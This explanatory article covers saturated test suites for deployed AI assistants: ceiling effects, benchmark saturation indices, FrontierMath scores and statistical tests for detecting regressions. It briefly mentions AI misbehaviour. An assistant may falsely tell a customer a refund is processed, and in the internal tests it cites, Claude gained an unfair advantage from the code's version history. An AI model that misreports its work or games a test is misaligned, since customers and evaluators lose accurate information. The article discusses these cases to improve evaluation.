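# Saturated evaluation metrics in deployed AI assistants, and the harder tests that restore their sensitivity

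## How deployed assistants are tested, and what a ceiling effect is

A saturated evaluation metric is a test score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes one version of a system from another. The problem arises with AI assistants, which answer questions and carry out tasks for users and are built on a large language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more text). The team behind an assistant usually reruns a fixed set of tests whenever something changes. Once the assistant has improved enough to pass nearly all of them, the score may stay high even when a change has made the assistant worse. Developers can write harder tests to recover the lost information, but these cost money to run and take work to maintain.

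### The parts of a test

Take a company whose assistant handles customer support by chat: refunds, cancellations, lost parcels. Its engineers have written 500 test conversations. Each one is a *task*, meaning an input (here a customer with a problem, often played by a second language model) together with a rule for deciding whether the output passes. One attempt by the assistant at one task is a *trial*. A *grader* applies the rule, and it can be a piece of code, another language model or a person. The 500 tasks, run and scored together, make up a *suite*. These terms largely follow Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that the maker of the Claude models published in January 2026. ("Eval" is the trade's short word for a test of this kind.)

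The guide describes a support task in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. Code checks whether the company's records show a closed ticket and a processed refund, and whether the log shows that the assistant verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. The conversation may take at most ten turns. A language model then uses a written rubric to judge whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the refund policy it had looked up. Checking the records matters because an assistant can tell a customer that a refund is on its way when none has been processed.

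A language model's output varies from run to run, so a single trial is weak evidence. An assistant that succeeds in 75% of trials at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), and the lower figure is the relevant one for customers who expect the same service every day. *CASPER* (2026), which proposes a way to choose which groups of tests to run first after a change, points out that a failed test in ordinary software often indicates a defect, whereas a language-model system sometimes fails by chance. The score for the whole suite can also be too coarse to show which behaviour changed. If the support suite's score drops by one percentage point, five more conversations have failed, but the score doesn't show whether all five were about refunds.

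### What changes in a stable deployment, and when the tests run

Once an assistant is in regular use, it mostly changes in small steps while its test suite stays more or less fixed. We call this a *stable deployment*. The developer may switch to a new version of the model or edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). Engineers may change the tools, such as the order database lookup, or the serving software that runs the model and passes text in and out. Any of these changes can cause a *regression*, where the assistant gets worse at something it could already do.

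An assistant can get worse even when its model hasn't changed. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, asking for less verbose answers. In combination with other prompt edits, the line hurt the quality of the code across three different models, and the company withdrew it four days later. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the harness, the software that wraps a model and manages its prompts, tools and memory of the conversation. Developers of the five coding assistants in the study released a new harness between 1.5 and 18 times a week. The researchers then held one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly over the series, and some early releases did better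 than later ones that used far more computation. With only 50 tasks, each worth two percentage points, the study could easily have missed modest changes in either direction.

The company in the example may not know that something has changed. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, noted that providers that rent out models over the internet often update them without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that such providers still rarely disclose version identifiers. A customer who sees different behaviour therefore cannot easily tell whether the cause is new model weights, a revised safety policy, a change in the serving system or randomness.

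So teams rerun their suites often. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen suite and running it automatically after any change to the model or its provider, the prompt templates, or the ranking of retrieved documents, and after major changes to the documents themselves. The new version may word its answers differently, but it must not break a constraint that the old one respected. After the trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic committed to running a broader suite on each model for every system prompt change, according to InfoQ (2026), a trade publication for software engineers. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) gives the best picture of the routine. It studies a working assistant that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of people a month. The assistant's main suite has 519 pass-or-fail questions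 and takes about three hours to run. She and Lin collected 574 runs of it over 52 days, or about eleven a day.

### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic's guide distinguishes capability suites from regression suites. A *capability suite* measures what the assistant can do well. It should start with tasks the assistant struggles with, so that the pass rate is low and the team has room to improve. A *regression suite* checks whether the assistant still handles everything it used to handle. Its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop signals that something has broken.

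Suppose a company's support assistant passed 300 of the 500 conversations in its test suite in the month before launch, and passes 490 of them a year later. The suite is now little help in improving the assistant, but the company still wants to know that the refunds and cancellations it covers work. Anthropic says such tasks "graduate", meaning that the company stops using them to find out whether the assistant can do something at all and runs them continuously to check that it still does so reliably.

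An assistant is meant to score near 100% on a regression suite, but it would also score that high if the tasks had become so easy for it that it could get notably worse and still pass nearly all of them. The guide states that a suite at 100% still tracks regressions but gives no signal for improvement. Such a suite detects a regression only if it is large enough, and in the right place, to make the assistant fail a task it used to pass.

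Software testers have dealt with a milder version of this problem for decades. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) includes the principle that tests wear out, meaning that the more often a team repeats the same tests, the fewer new defects it finds with them. It makes an exception for automated regression testing, where repetition can help. The principle and the exception are compatible in conventional software because a regression test there usually checks one specific behaviour and fails whenever somebody breaks it. Tests reveal an assistant's faults less reliably, because a somewhat weaker model still gets most refunds right.

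Educators faced this problem too. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an essay by the education researcher James Popham for an American teachers' association, describes how the psychologist Robert Glaser worked in the late 1950s with teaching materials that their makers revised until practically every student learned the content. Scores bunched near the top, so the usual way of interpreting a score, by comparing it with other students' scores, was no longer useful. In 1963 Glaser proposed interpreting scores against a defined body of skill instead, for example by reporting that a student can spell 90% of the 250 words on a list. Popham and a colleague went further in 1969 and, as ASCD (1973) reports, declared the spread of scores irrelevant when teachers interpret a test this way.

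A company can read its regression suite score as Glaser would, as the share of situations the assistant handles, and a score of 98% is then good news. But the company also uses the suite to compare each new version of the assistant with the previous one. Glaser thought near-perfect scores made such comparisons between test-takers meaningless.

### The ceiling effect

Psychologists and statisticians say a measure has a *ceiling effect* when real differences at the top of its scale no longer change the score. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, identify two elements in dictionary definitions of the term. First, values bunch near the maximum, which makes the measure insensitive to changes in the underlying quantity. Second, the distribution changes shape, typically with less variation, which can make the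 usual statistical methods unreliable.

A ceiling effect can hide a decline when students know much more than the questions demand, because they can lose some ability and still answer almost everything correctly. The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing that She and Lin also apply to their assistant, gives the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Suppose a class takes a twenty-question exam, and the students' ability is 5 units above the difficulty of the questions. They average 19.9 marks. If they forget enough over the summer to lose one unit of ability, they average 19.6, and the teacher notices nothing. On an exam whose difficulty matches their original ability (d = 0), the same loss lowers their average from 10 marks to 5.4. Scores also vary less near the top, which makes a drop of a given size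 easier to detect, but not by nearly enough to make up for the drop being so much smaller.

Dementia screening has a well-documented ceiling effect. Doctors often use the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test, but some prefer the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), which was made harder in order to detect mild impairment. Both are scored out of 30. *Relationship between the Montreal Cognitive Assessment and Mini-mental State Examination* (Trzepacz, Hochstetler and colleagues, 2015) compared results from 219 healthy older people and 299 with mild cognitive impairment. In both groups combined, 71.4% scored between 28 and 30 on the MMSE, compared with 18.1% on the MoCA. Of the mildly impaired, 98.3% scored within the MMSE's normal range, partly because the research programme had required a score in that range to enrol anyone as mildly impaired.

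Those percentages make the harder test's benefit look clearer than it is. In an earlier validation study that Trzepacz and colleagues cite, the MoCA identified 90% of mildly impaired people and the MMSE 18%, with a cut-off of 25 points on both. Because people tend to score lower on the harder test, using the same cut-off inflates its detection rate. The MoCA also flagged 13% of healthy people, while the MMSE flagged none. In the 2015 data, the gap between the average healthy and the average impaired person grew from 1.2 points on the MMSE to 2.2 on the MoCA, but the spread of scores within each group grew by at least as much. This comparison somewhat favours the MMSE, because the programme had used it to sort people into the groups. Still, a harder test can reduce the crowding of scores near the maximum without separating two groups any more cleanly.

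A cluster of scores near the maximum does not prove that a ceiling has hidden a difference. Šimkovic and Träuble recount a dispute over a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Simone Schnall, in which people who had first seen words about cleanliness judged moral offences less harshly. A replication found no difference. Schnall replied that no difference could have appeared because many participants in the replication had given the maximum rating. Other researchers reanalysed the data in half a dozen ways. One of them simulated ratings with a similar ceiling and found that the replication would still have detected the original effect 70 to 84% of the time. The parties agreed on little except that the standard tests become problematic near a ceiling.

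### Mastered, too easy, or never covered

A 98% score on the support suite may reflect any of three situations, which readers of test scores often confuse.

The assistant may have mastered the job. In that case, the 500 conversations resemble what customers ask, including the awkward cases, and the assistant would start to fail some of them if it got worse. The high score is then accurate, and the company should keep these tasks as they are.

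The tasks may be too easy to reveal a decline. For example, every customer in the refund conversations might give a correct order number and make only one request. An assistant that has become worse at handling muddled, three-part complaints would still pass, for the same reason that the strong class kept scoring nineteen and a half. This is a true ceiling effect, and a test suite is saturated when this effect stops its results from distinguishing between versions of the assistant. Harder refund conversations would help reveal the decline.

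Alternatively, the suite may never have covered the behaviour. If none of the 500 customers returns to a conversation after a week's absence, the company can break that function completely without changing the score. Harder refund conversations would not reveal the fault; the company needs conversations that include such a return. In the harness study, every concrete case of degraded quality that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented had passed all of the project's automated checks, which tested whether the software functioned and did not measure how well the assistant did its work. Testers have no reliable way to rule out such gaps. For conventional software, they can cover the possible inputs systematically, for example by trying the values at the edge of each permitted range, but *Test Before You Deploy* finds no equivalent method for a system that accepts anything a person might type.

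One suite can have more than one of these conditions at once, as the MMSE does. *Is the MMSE enough for MCI?*, a recent review, attributes the test's weakness in detecting early decline both to scores that cluster near the maximum and to a shortage of questions on episodic memory, planning and complex attention, where early decline tends to show.

A suite of written tasks is an *offline test*, which a team runs without real users. It is fast and repeatable and puts no customer at risk, but it can give false confidence if the tasks do not resemble real use. In an *A/B test*, the company gives two versions of the assistant to different groups of real users and compares outcomes, such as how many customers get their problem solved. This takes days or weeks and a lot of traffic. *Production monitoring* tracks errors, complaints and other measurements in the live system. It can reveal behaviour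 that nobody thought to write a task for, but only after the trouble has reached customers, and the data are noisy. When Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, its staff at first had difficulty distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback, and its offline tests did not initially reproduce the problems.

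## Why scores rise until a test suite stops telling systems apart

In our example, the assistant went from passing 300 of the support suite's 500 conversations to passing 490 within a year. Some causes of a rise like this make the assistant better for customers, while others only make it better at these 500 conversations.

### What pushes scores up

The most obvious reason scores rise is that models improve. SWE-bench Verified is a public test in which a model has to repair real faults in well-known Python programs. According to a guide from Anthropic, the best scores on it rose from 30% to over 80% within a year, though the guide elsewhere gives the starting point as 40%. Progress then seems to slow, because only the hardest tasks remain and a change in ability barely moves a score near the top. The code review startup Qodo was at first unimpressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.5 because it had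 tested the model on coding tasks that a model answers in one go. The gains were on longer, more complex tasks, and Qodo saw them clearly only after writing new tests.

Teams also raise the score by using the suite as intended. Anthropic advises them to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and to keep adding tasks based on failures that users report. Engineers change the assistant until it passes each task, and the task stays in the suite. After a few years, most of the suite tests for faults that engineers have already fixed, so the assistant will pass nearly all of it whether or not it has improved on problems that nobody has reported yet.

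Repeated tuning can raise the score without improving the assistant. Suppose the engineers try twenty wordings of the system prompt, and the assistant can handle 90% of the conversations customers might start with any of them. On 500 test conversations, the wordings' scores will differ by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points if the results are independent. The best of the twenty will score about 92.5% on average. The team keeps that wording and records a gain, though the assistant serves customers no better than before. A team that runs its suite about eleven times a day, like the one She and Lin studied, has many opportunities to do this.

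Tuning can also worsen behaviour that the suite doesn't test. Anthropic warns that if the tasks only check whether an assistant searches the web when it should, the team may end up with an assistant that searches for almost everything. That assistant would still get a perfect score on those tasks.

Test questions or answers can leak into a model's training data. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 encountered about 4.7 million samples from existing tests during training. Private suites can leak in other ways. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the code's version history, which still contained work from earlier trials. A company creates a similar problem when it pastes a failed test conversation into its system prompt as a worked example.

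Access to a test doesn't always raise the score, though. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI runs, and it can see 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept to itself. Leakage would produce the opposite pattern. (With so few problems, the difference is not statistically significant.)

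Even if a team adds hard tasks, the old easy ones can dominate the average. Suppose the company adds 50 difficult conversations to its 500, and the assistant passes 20 of the new ones and 490 of the old ones. The overall score is now 510 out of 550, or 92.7%. If a later change halves the assistant's success on the difficult conversations, their pass rate falls by 20 points, but the overall score falls by less than two. With 5,000 old conversations instead of 500, the overall score would fall by only about 0.2 points.

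### A study of 60 benchmarks

Most of the evidence on how common saturation is comes from *benchmarks*, the public test suites developers use to compare their models. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published between January 2022 and November 2025, and two more in highly cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, clear scoring rules and reasonably current results for several models, and dropped those that had appeared in fewer than five developer reports. They then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The final 60 were between one month and nine and a half years old.

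In this study, a benchmark is *saturated* when the leading models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are too close together but not near the ceiling, the benchmark is *stagnated*. The definition does not depend on matching human performance, since two models can both beat people and still differ from each other.

Two of the 60 benchmarks show that the top models can score almost the same whether or not they are near the maximum. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of five problems. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to prevent leakage, the top five were about as close together but scored around 79%, leaving about a fifth of the marks unearned.

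A plateau like LiveBench's may end when a better kind of model arrives. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, in which the share of problems solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%. Pooling the runs of every available model raised the share to 57%, and the author guessed that more runs would never take those models past 70%. That guess concerned the models of the time, so it is weak evidence of the benchmark's own ceiling. A later model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

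### The saturation index

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the score of the best model, s₁, and of the fifth-best, s₅, and compute

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the amount by which chance would make it vary. S falls from near 1 to near 0 as the gap grows relative to SE. A value of 0.7 or more counts as "high" saturation, and 0.9 or more as "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

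Normally m would be the number of tasks, n. The paper uses the square root of n instead. Its benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and with the full n, the largest would have standard errors so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated. The paper describes the square root as a trade-off and gives no statistical derivation.

This choice can change whether a benchmark counts as saturated. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 1,000 tasks and the fifth-best scores 93%. With the square root, m is about 32, the standard error is 6 percentage points, R is 0.34 and S is 0.89, so the benchmark is highly saturated. With all 1,000 tasks, the same models and tasks give a standard error of 1.06 points, an R of 1.88 and an S of 0.03, which falls in the "low" category.

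Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depend on such choices. When they used the full n, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same one of the five bands. When they ignored the number of tasks altogether, the correlation was 0.88 and 23.3% stayed in the same band. When they compared the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth, the figures were 0.92 and 48.3%. They note that most benchmarks that moved went to a neighbouring band, and conclude that the ordering is stable. That seems right, but the figure of 29 out of 60 is based on the bands, so it is much less secure than the ordering. A larger m always lowers S, so using the full n could only have reduced the count.

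The labels are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. With the full n, MATH-500's saturation would drop from 0.92 to about 0.14, which counts as low. Yet the gap between its first and fifth models would still be only 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require to call a difference significant.

The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the ceiling. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so leading models with similar scores always count as near it. LiveBench, for example, gets a 0.99, higher than MATH-500. The 29 benchmarks therefore fail to separate the leading models, for whatever reason, and some of them have stagnated.

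### Which benchmarks saturate

The researchers also recorded properties of each benchmark, such as who wrote the questions and whether the answers were public, and used a regression to find which were associated with saturation. Age and number of tasks were the most consistent predictors. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with more tasks were less saturated.

Saturation is only weakly related to a benchmark's age. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The trend was not statistically significant, and it is perhaps more informative that so many of the youngest benchmarks had already saturated. After adjusting for age, the authors also found no significant link between saturation and how often researchers cited a benchmark, how fast its citations grew,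 or how often developers reported results on it. They suspect that developers gradually optimise for any target that stays fixed, which would fit the tuning and leakage described above, but they say their data cannot establish the mechanism.

The effect of size is partly arithmetic. The formula includes the number of tasks, so a larger benchmark gets a lower index than a smaller one with the same scores. The practical advice still holds, because more tasks make it easier to tell two models apart.

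Several supposed safeguards made no reliable difference. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. There was also no meaningful difference between the 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers and the 28 with fixed choices, a more balanced comparison, or between the 14 that generate their questions from templates and the 46 that don't. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

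Expert authorship did seem to help. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as the reasoning test ARC-AGI, had resisted saturation for years. However, benchmarks with different kinds of authorship also differed a lot in age, so the paper reports this result cautiously. The resistance may not last, either. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared published scores in August 2026. Among the leading models it surveyed, the best score was 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the second edition, and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the third. The next month, OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Agarwal and Jain also found that leading developers had stopped reporting results on MATH-500 and MMLU, a much older test of general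 knowledge.

All this concerns rival models on public benchmarks. A company with a deployed assistant compares successive versions of one product on its own tasks. These versions usually differ less than rival models do, so they are harder to tell apart. But the company can repeat its tests as often as its budget allows and look at the result of every task, whereas a public leaderboard often shows only a total. The study can't be used to estimate what share of companies' own test suites are saturated.

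### How fast a hard test can fill up: FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models. Those models at first solved less than 2% of the new problems. When their scores began to rise, Epoch AI added a harder group, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the original set of 50 problems, two of them public. Most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on a small piece of research and condensed it into a question whose answer a computer can check. Epoch AI warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

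*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), puts the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. Later that year, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, though not the same six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Fourteen months after the launch, the best score was 97.6%.

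| Model | Version of the test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (July 2025) | 1 | about 5% | 量子位 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 19% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 83.0% | 量子位 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 90.2% | 量子位 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 2 | 97.6% | 量子位 |

The two versions differ. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 12 faulty problems and removed 7 others in June 2026, leaving 43. Some of the jump from 38% to 83% probably comes from these repairs. Even so, scores on the second version alone rose from a level that left some room for improvement to one that left almost none. Two of the 43 problems are public, and a model that solves 40 of the other 41 scores 97.6%.

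OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" Tier 4, meaning that it scored high. Epoch AI also called the tier saturated, because each problem had now been solved at least once by some model. On Akhtar and colleagues' index, however, the tier is only moderately saturated. Putting the scores of the top three models in the table into the formula gives an S of about 0.44, because Astra is still almost 15 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

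Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. In the first benchmark run, Astra solved two of them and four other models solved none. The formula gives these results a high S, about 0.78, so it rates a test that the models have barely started on as more saturated than one they have almost finished. The Erdős test meets the index paper's definition of stagnated, but that would change as soon as a new model solved twenty of its problems. A team that relied on the index alone to decide which test to replace would drop the Erdős test and keep the one that models have almost finished.

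### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined skill, leading models that all score near its ceiling may simply have mastered that skill. In their view, saturation becomes a problem when scores bunch together because the test is too small or too shallow to reveal remaining differences, such as how well the models handle unfamiliar cases.

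The score alone can't show which of these has happened. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved only three of its problems, and 量子位 notes that even those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. That similarity is evidence of mastery, but it took a person reading the solution to find it, because the automatic grader checks only the final answer.

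## The statistics of detecting a regression near the ceiling

Suppose an update makes the support assistant slightly worse at everything. Whether the team notices depends on how far the suite's score falls relative to its random variation between runs. Both the drop and the variation depend on how difficult the tasks are for the assistant.

### Why easy tasks hide a decline

In testing, an *item response curve* (an "item" is a single question) plots the chance of passing a task against the assistant's ability. It is usually S-shaped. The Rasch formula from the exam example produces a curve with this shape. A very weak assistant almost always fails the task and a very strong one almost always passes, so the curve is flat at both ends. It is steepest where the assistant passes half the time.

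Under the Rasch formula, if the assistant has a chance p of passing a task and loses a small amount of ability δ, that chance falls by about δ·p(1 − p). The drop is about 0.25δ for a task it used to pass half the time, but only about 0.0099δ for a task it used to pass 99% of the time.

In a suite of n such tasks, the loss removes about δ·n·p(1 − p) passes. This is the signal the team hopes to see. Even if nothing changes, the number of passes varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(n·p(1 − p)), which is the noise. Dividing the signal by the noise gives

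signal-to-noise ratio = δ·√(n·p(1 − p))

In practice, the team compares two noisy runs, which lowers the ratio by a factor of about 1.4 at every level of difficulty. The quantity under the root, n·p(1 − p), is the suite's *information* about the assistant's ability.

The table shows the results of these formulas for 500 equally difficult tasks and a loss of 0.2 units of ability, which would lower a 50% chance of passing to 45%.

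| Chance of passing each task | Passes lost | Standard deviation of one run | Signal-to-noise ratio | Tasks needed to match 500 at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 11.2 | 2.24 | 500 |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7 | 1.34 | about 1,400 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.97 | about 2,600 |
| 99% | 1 | 2.2 | 0.44 | about 12,600 |

Tasks that the assistant passes 99% of the time carry about 1/25 as much information as tasks it passes half the time (0.0099 against 0.25), so the team needs about 25 times as many of the 99% tasks to detect the same decline.

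A harder tier that the assistant nearly always fails would be no better than the saturated suite at catching a small regression, because p(1 − p) is the same at 1% as at 99%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which tries to shorten a collection of 5,255 test items, notes that items nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails use up computing time without distinguishing between the models.

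The factor of 25 is only a rough guide, because real tasks have curves of different steepness, and a steeper curve carries more information. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) also cites two earlier studies in which item response models worked poorly for language models. The general conclusion is more reliable than the exact figure, since any curve that levels off at the top has a slope near zero there.

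A bigger limitation is that the curve describes a general loss of ability, but some regressions are more specific. If an engineer breaks the refund tool, the assistant will fail easy refund tasks as well as hard ones, and a suite of easy tasks will reveal the fault immediately.

### Noise shrinks near the ceiling, but the signal shrinks faster

Scores vary less at random near the ceiling, but the effect of a regression shrinks even more, so a saturated suite can miss it. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference between two models' results was usually close to p(1 − p), so it fell as scores approached 100%. Between a pass rate of 50% and one of 99%, the standard deviation shrinks about fivefold, while the change in score caused by a small loss of ability shrinks about 25-fold.

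With 500 tasks, a fall from 99% to 97% is much easier to detect than a fall from 50% to 48%, because it is 2.3 standard deviations of the difference between two runs rather than 0.6. But a small decline in the assistant's ability won't take the score from 99% to 97%. On the Rasch curve, that drop requires a loss of about 1.1 units of ability, compared with 0.08 units for the drop from 50% to 48%.

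Repeated trials make small regressions easier to detect. Wang found that most of the noise in a comparison typically comes from each model varying its answers to the same question, which a team can average out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the team runs each problem once and compares the totals. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduced that to between 2 and 4 points. But easy tasks need many more trials, because about 25 trials at a 99% pass rate provide as much information as one at 50%.

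A stricter scoring rule does not make a regression near the ceiling easier to detect. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing companies' AI agents, counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all of three to five trials. With five trials per task, an assistant that succeeds in 98% of trials would score about 90% under this rule. Although this score is further from the ceiling, by the Rasch formula it contains slightly less information than the five separate results. The rule is still useful for measuring consistency.

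### What a perfect score leaves open

An assistant that passes every task in a test suite may still fail some customers. Suppose it fails a fraction f of all conversations, and the suite is a random sample of 300 of them. The chance that it passes all 300 is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is about 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score is therefore compatible with any failure rate up to about 1%.

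For n tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Drug researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a drug safety guide, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The true rate may be far below the limit.

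For a product that handles a million conversations a day, a perfect score on 300 tasks is consistent with up to 10,000 failed conversations daily. With 500 tasks, the limit is 6,000. To lower it to 100, the company would need 30,000 tasks without a failure. If a change raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, failed conversations rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a day, but the 300-task suite still has a 22% chance of returning a perfect score.

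The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of customers' tasks. If the test tasks are easier, the real failure rate could be well above 3/n.

The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero at a score of 100%, as if the team knew the failure rate exactly. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against error bars of this kind for small suites. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which extends from 84% to 100% for 20 passes out of 20.

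### Comparing two versions task by task

A company that tests two versions of its assistant on the same tasks can do better than compare their totals. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the reasoning for language models. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of their difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. On shared tasks it is

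SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·r·SE_A·SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two versions' results. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, the variance halves. Two versions of one assistant tend to find the same tasks difficult, so the saving can be larger, and it costs nothing because the team has already run the tasks. Near the ceiling, though, it depends on the two versions failing the same few tasks. If their failures are scattered at random, pairing gains almost nothing.

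Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a comparison needs. Under plausible assumptions, a team needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Miller analysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Its real standard error was three times the estimate that assumes independence, because a model that misunderstands a passage gets several questions wrong. A support suite with ten variations on each of 50 situations has the same problem.

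Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, turned paired comparison into a test for regressions. The researchers work at Amazon and wanted to know whether changes that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. Their method begins by sorting tasks into a two-by-two table. This one shows their results for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, before and after a change that made it handle its working memory of the text with less numerical precision:

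| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 11,139 | 453 |
| Old version fails | 395 | 8,295 |

The score fell by 0.29 percentage points, from 57.15% to 56.87% (the figures are rounded). The only evidence about which version is better comes from the 848 *flips*, the tasks whose result changed. The versions agree on the other 19,434 tasks. If the new version is no worse, a flip is as likely to be a new pass as a new failure, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is then the chance of getting at least 453 heads in 848 tosses, about 0.025.

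This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, named after Quinn McNemar, who published the original version in 1947. "Exact" means it uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of an approximation, which matters when there are few flips. "One-sided" means it tests only for a decline, which halves the p-value when the score has fallen. The test remains valid even though the assistant's behavior is random. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness tests for medical AI, explains that one trial per task is enough because the two kinds of flip are equally likely if each task has the same chance of passing under both versions.

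### Combining several suites

A company usually has several suites, and a change may harm only one of them. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to reach a single decision:

- The *pooled* test adds up the new failures and new passes from all suites and treats them as one large suite. It works best when a change does a little damage everywhere.
- The *max drop* test finds the suite with the most striking decline, relative to its number of flips. It then simulates fair coin tosses for every suite to see how often chance alone would produce a worst case at least that bad. It works best when the damage is in one place.
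- *Fisher's method* calculates a p-value for each suite and combines them. In the authors' simulations, it was a compromise between the other two.

One of their experiments shows why the choice matters. They stored the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit. The model's overall score fell by only 0.11 points, and the pooled test found no significant change (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a suite of difficult science questions, the model had 17 new failures and only 4 new passes. Both the max drop test (p = 0.014) and Fisher's method (p = 0.013) detected the decline.

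The paper's method flags a change if any of the three p-values is below 5%. Checking all three makes a harmful change more likely to be caught, but it also makes a false alarm more likely when the change is harmless. In theory, the false alarm rate could reach 15%, though it stayed well below that in the paper's simulations.

### What the tests found on Llama and Mistral models

The experiments used six public suites with 25,282 tasks in total. The 70B model was tested on only 20,282 of them, because the authors left out a mathematics suite that their software could not grade properly for that model. They began with four changes to how they ran Llama 3.1 8B that should have made no difference. They reran the same command, switched serving software, used one processor instead of eight, and moved to an older type of processor.

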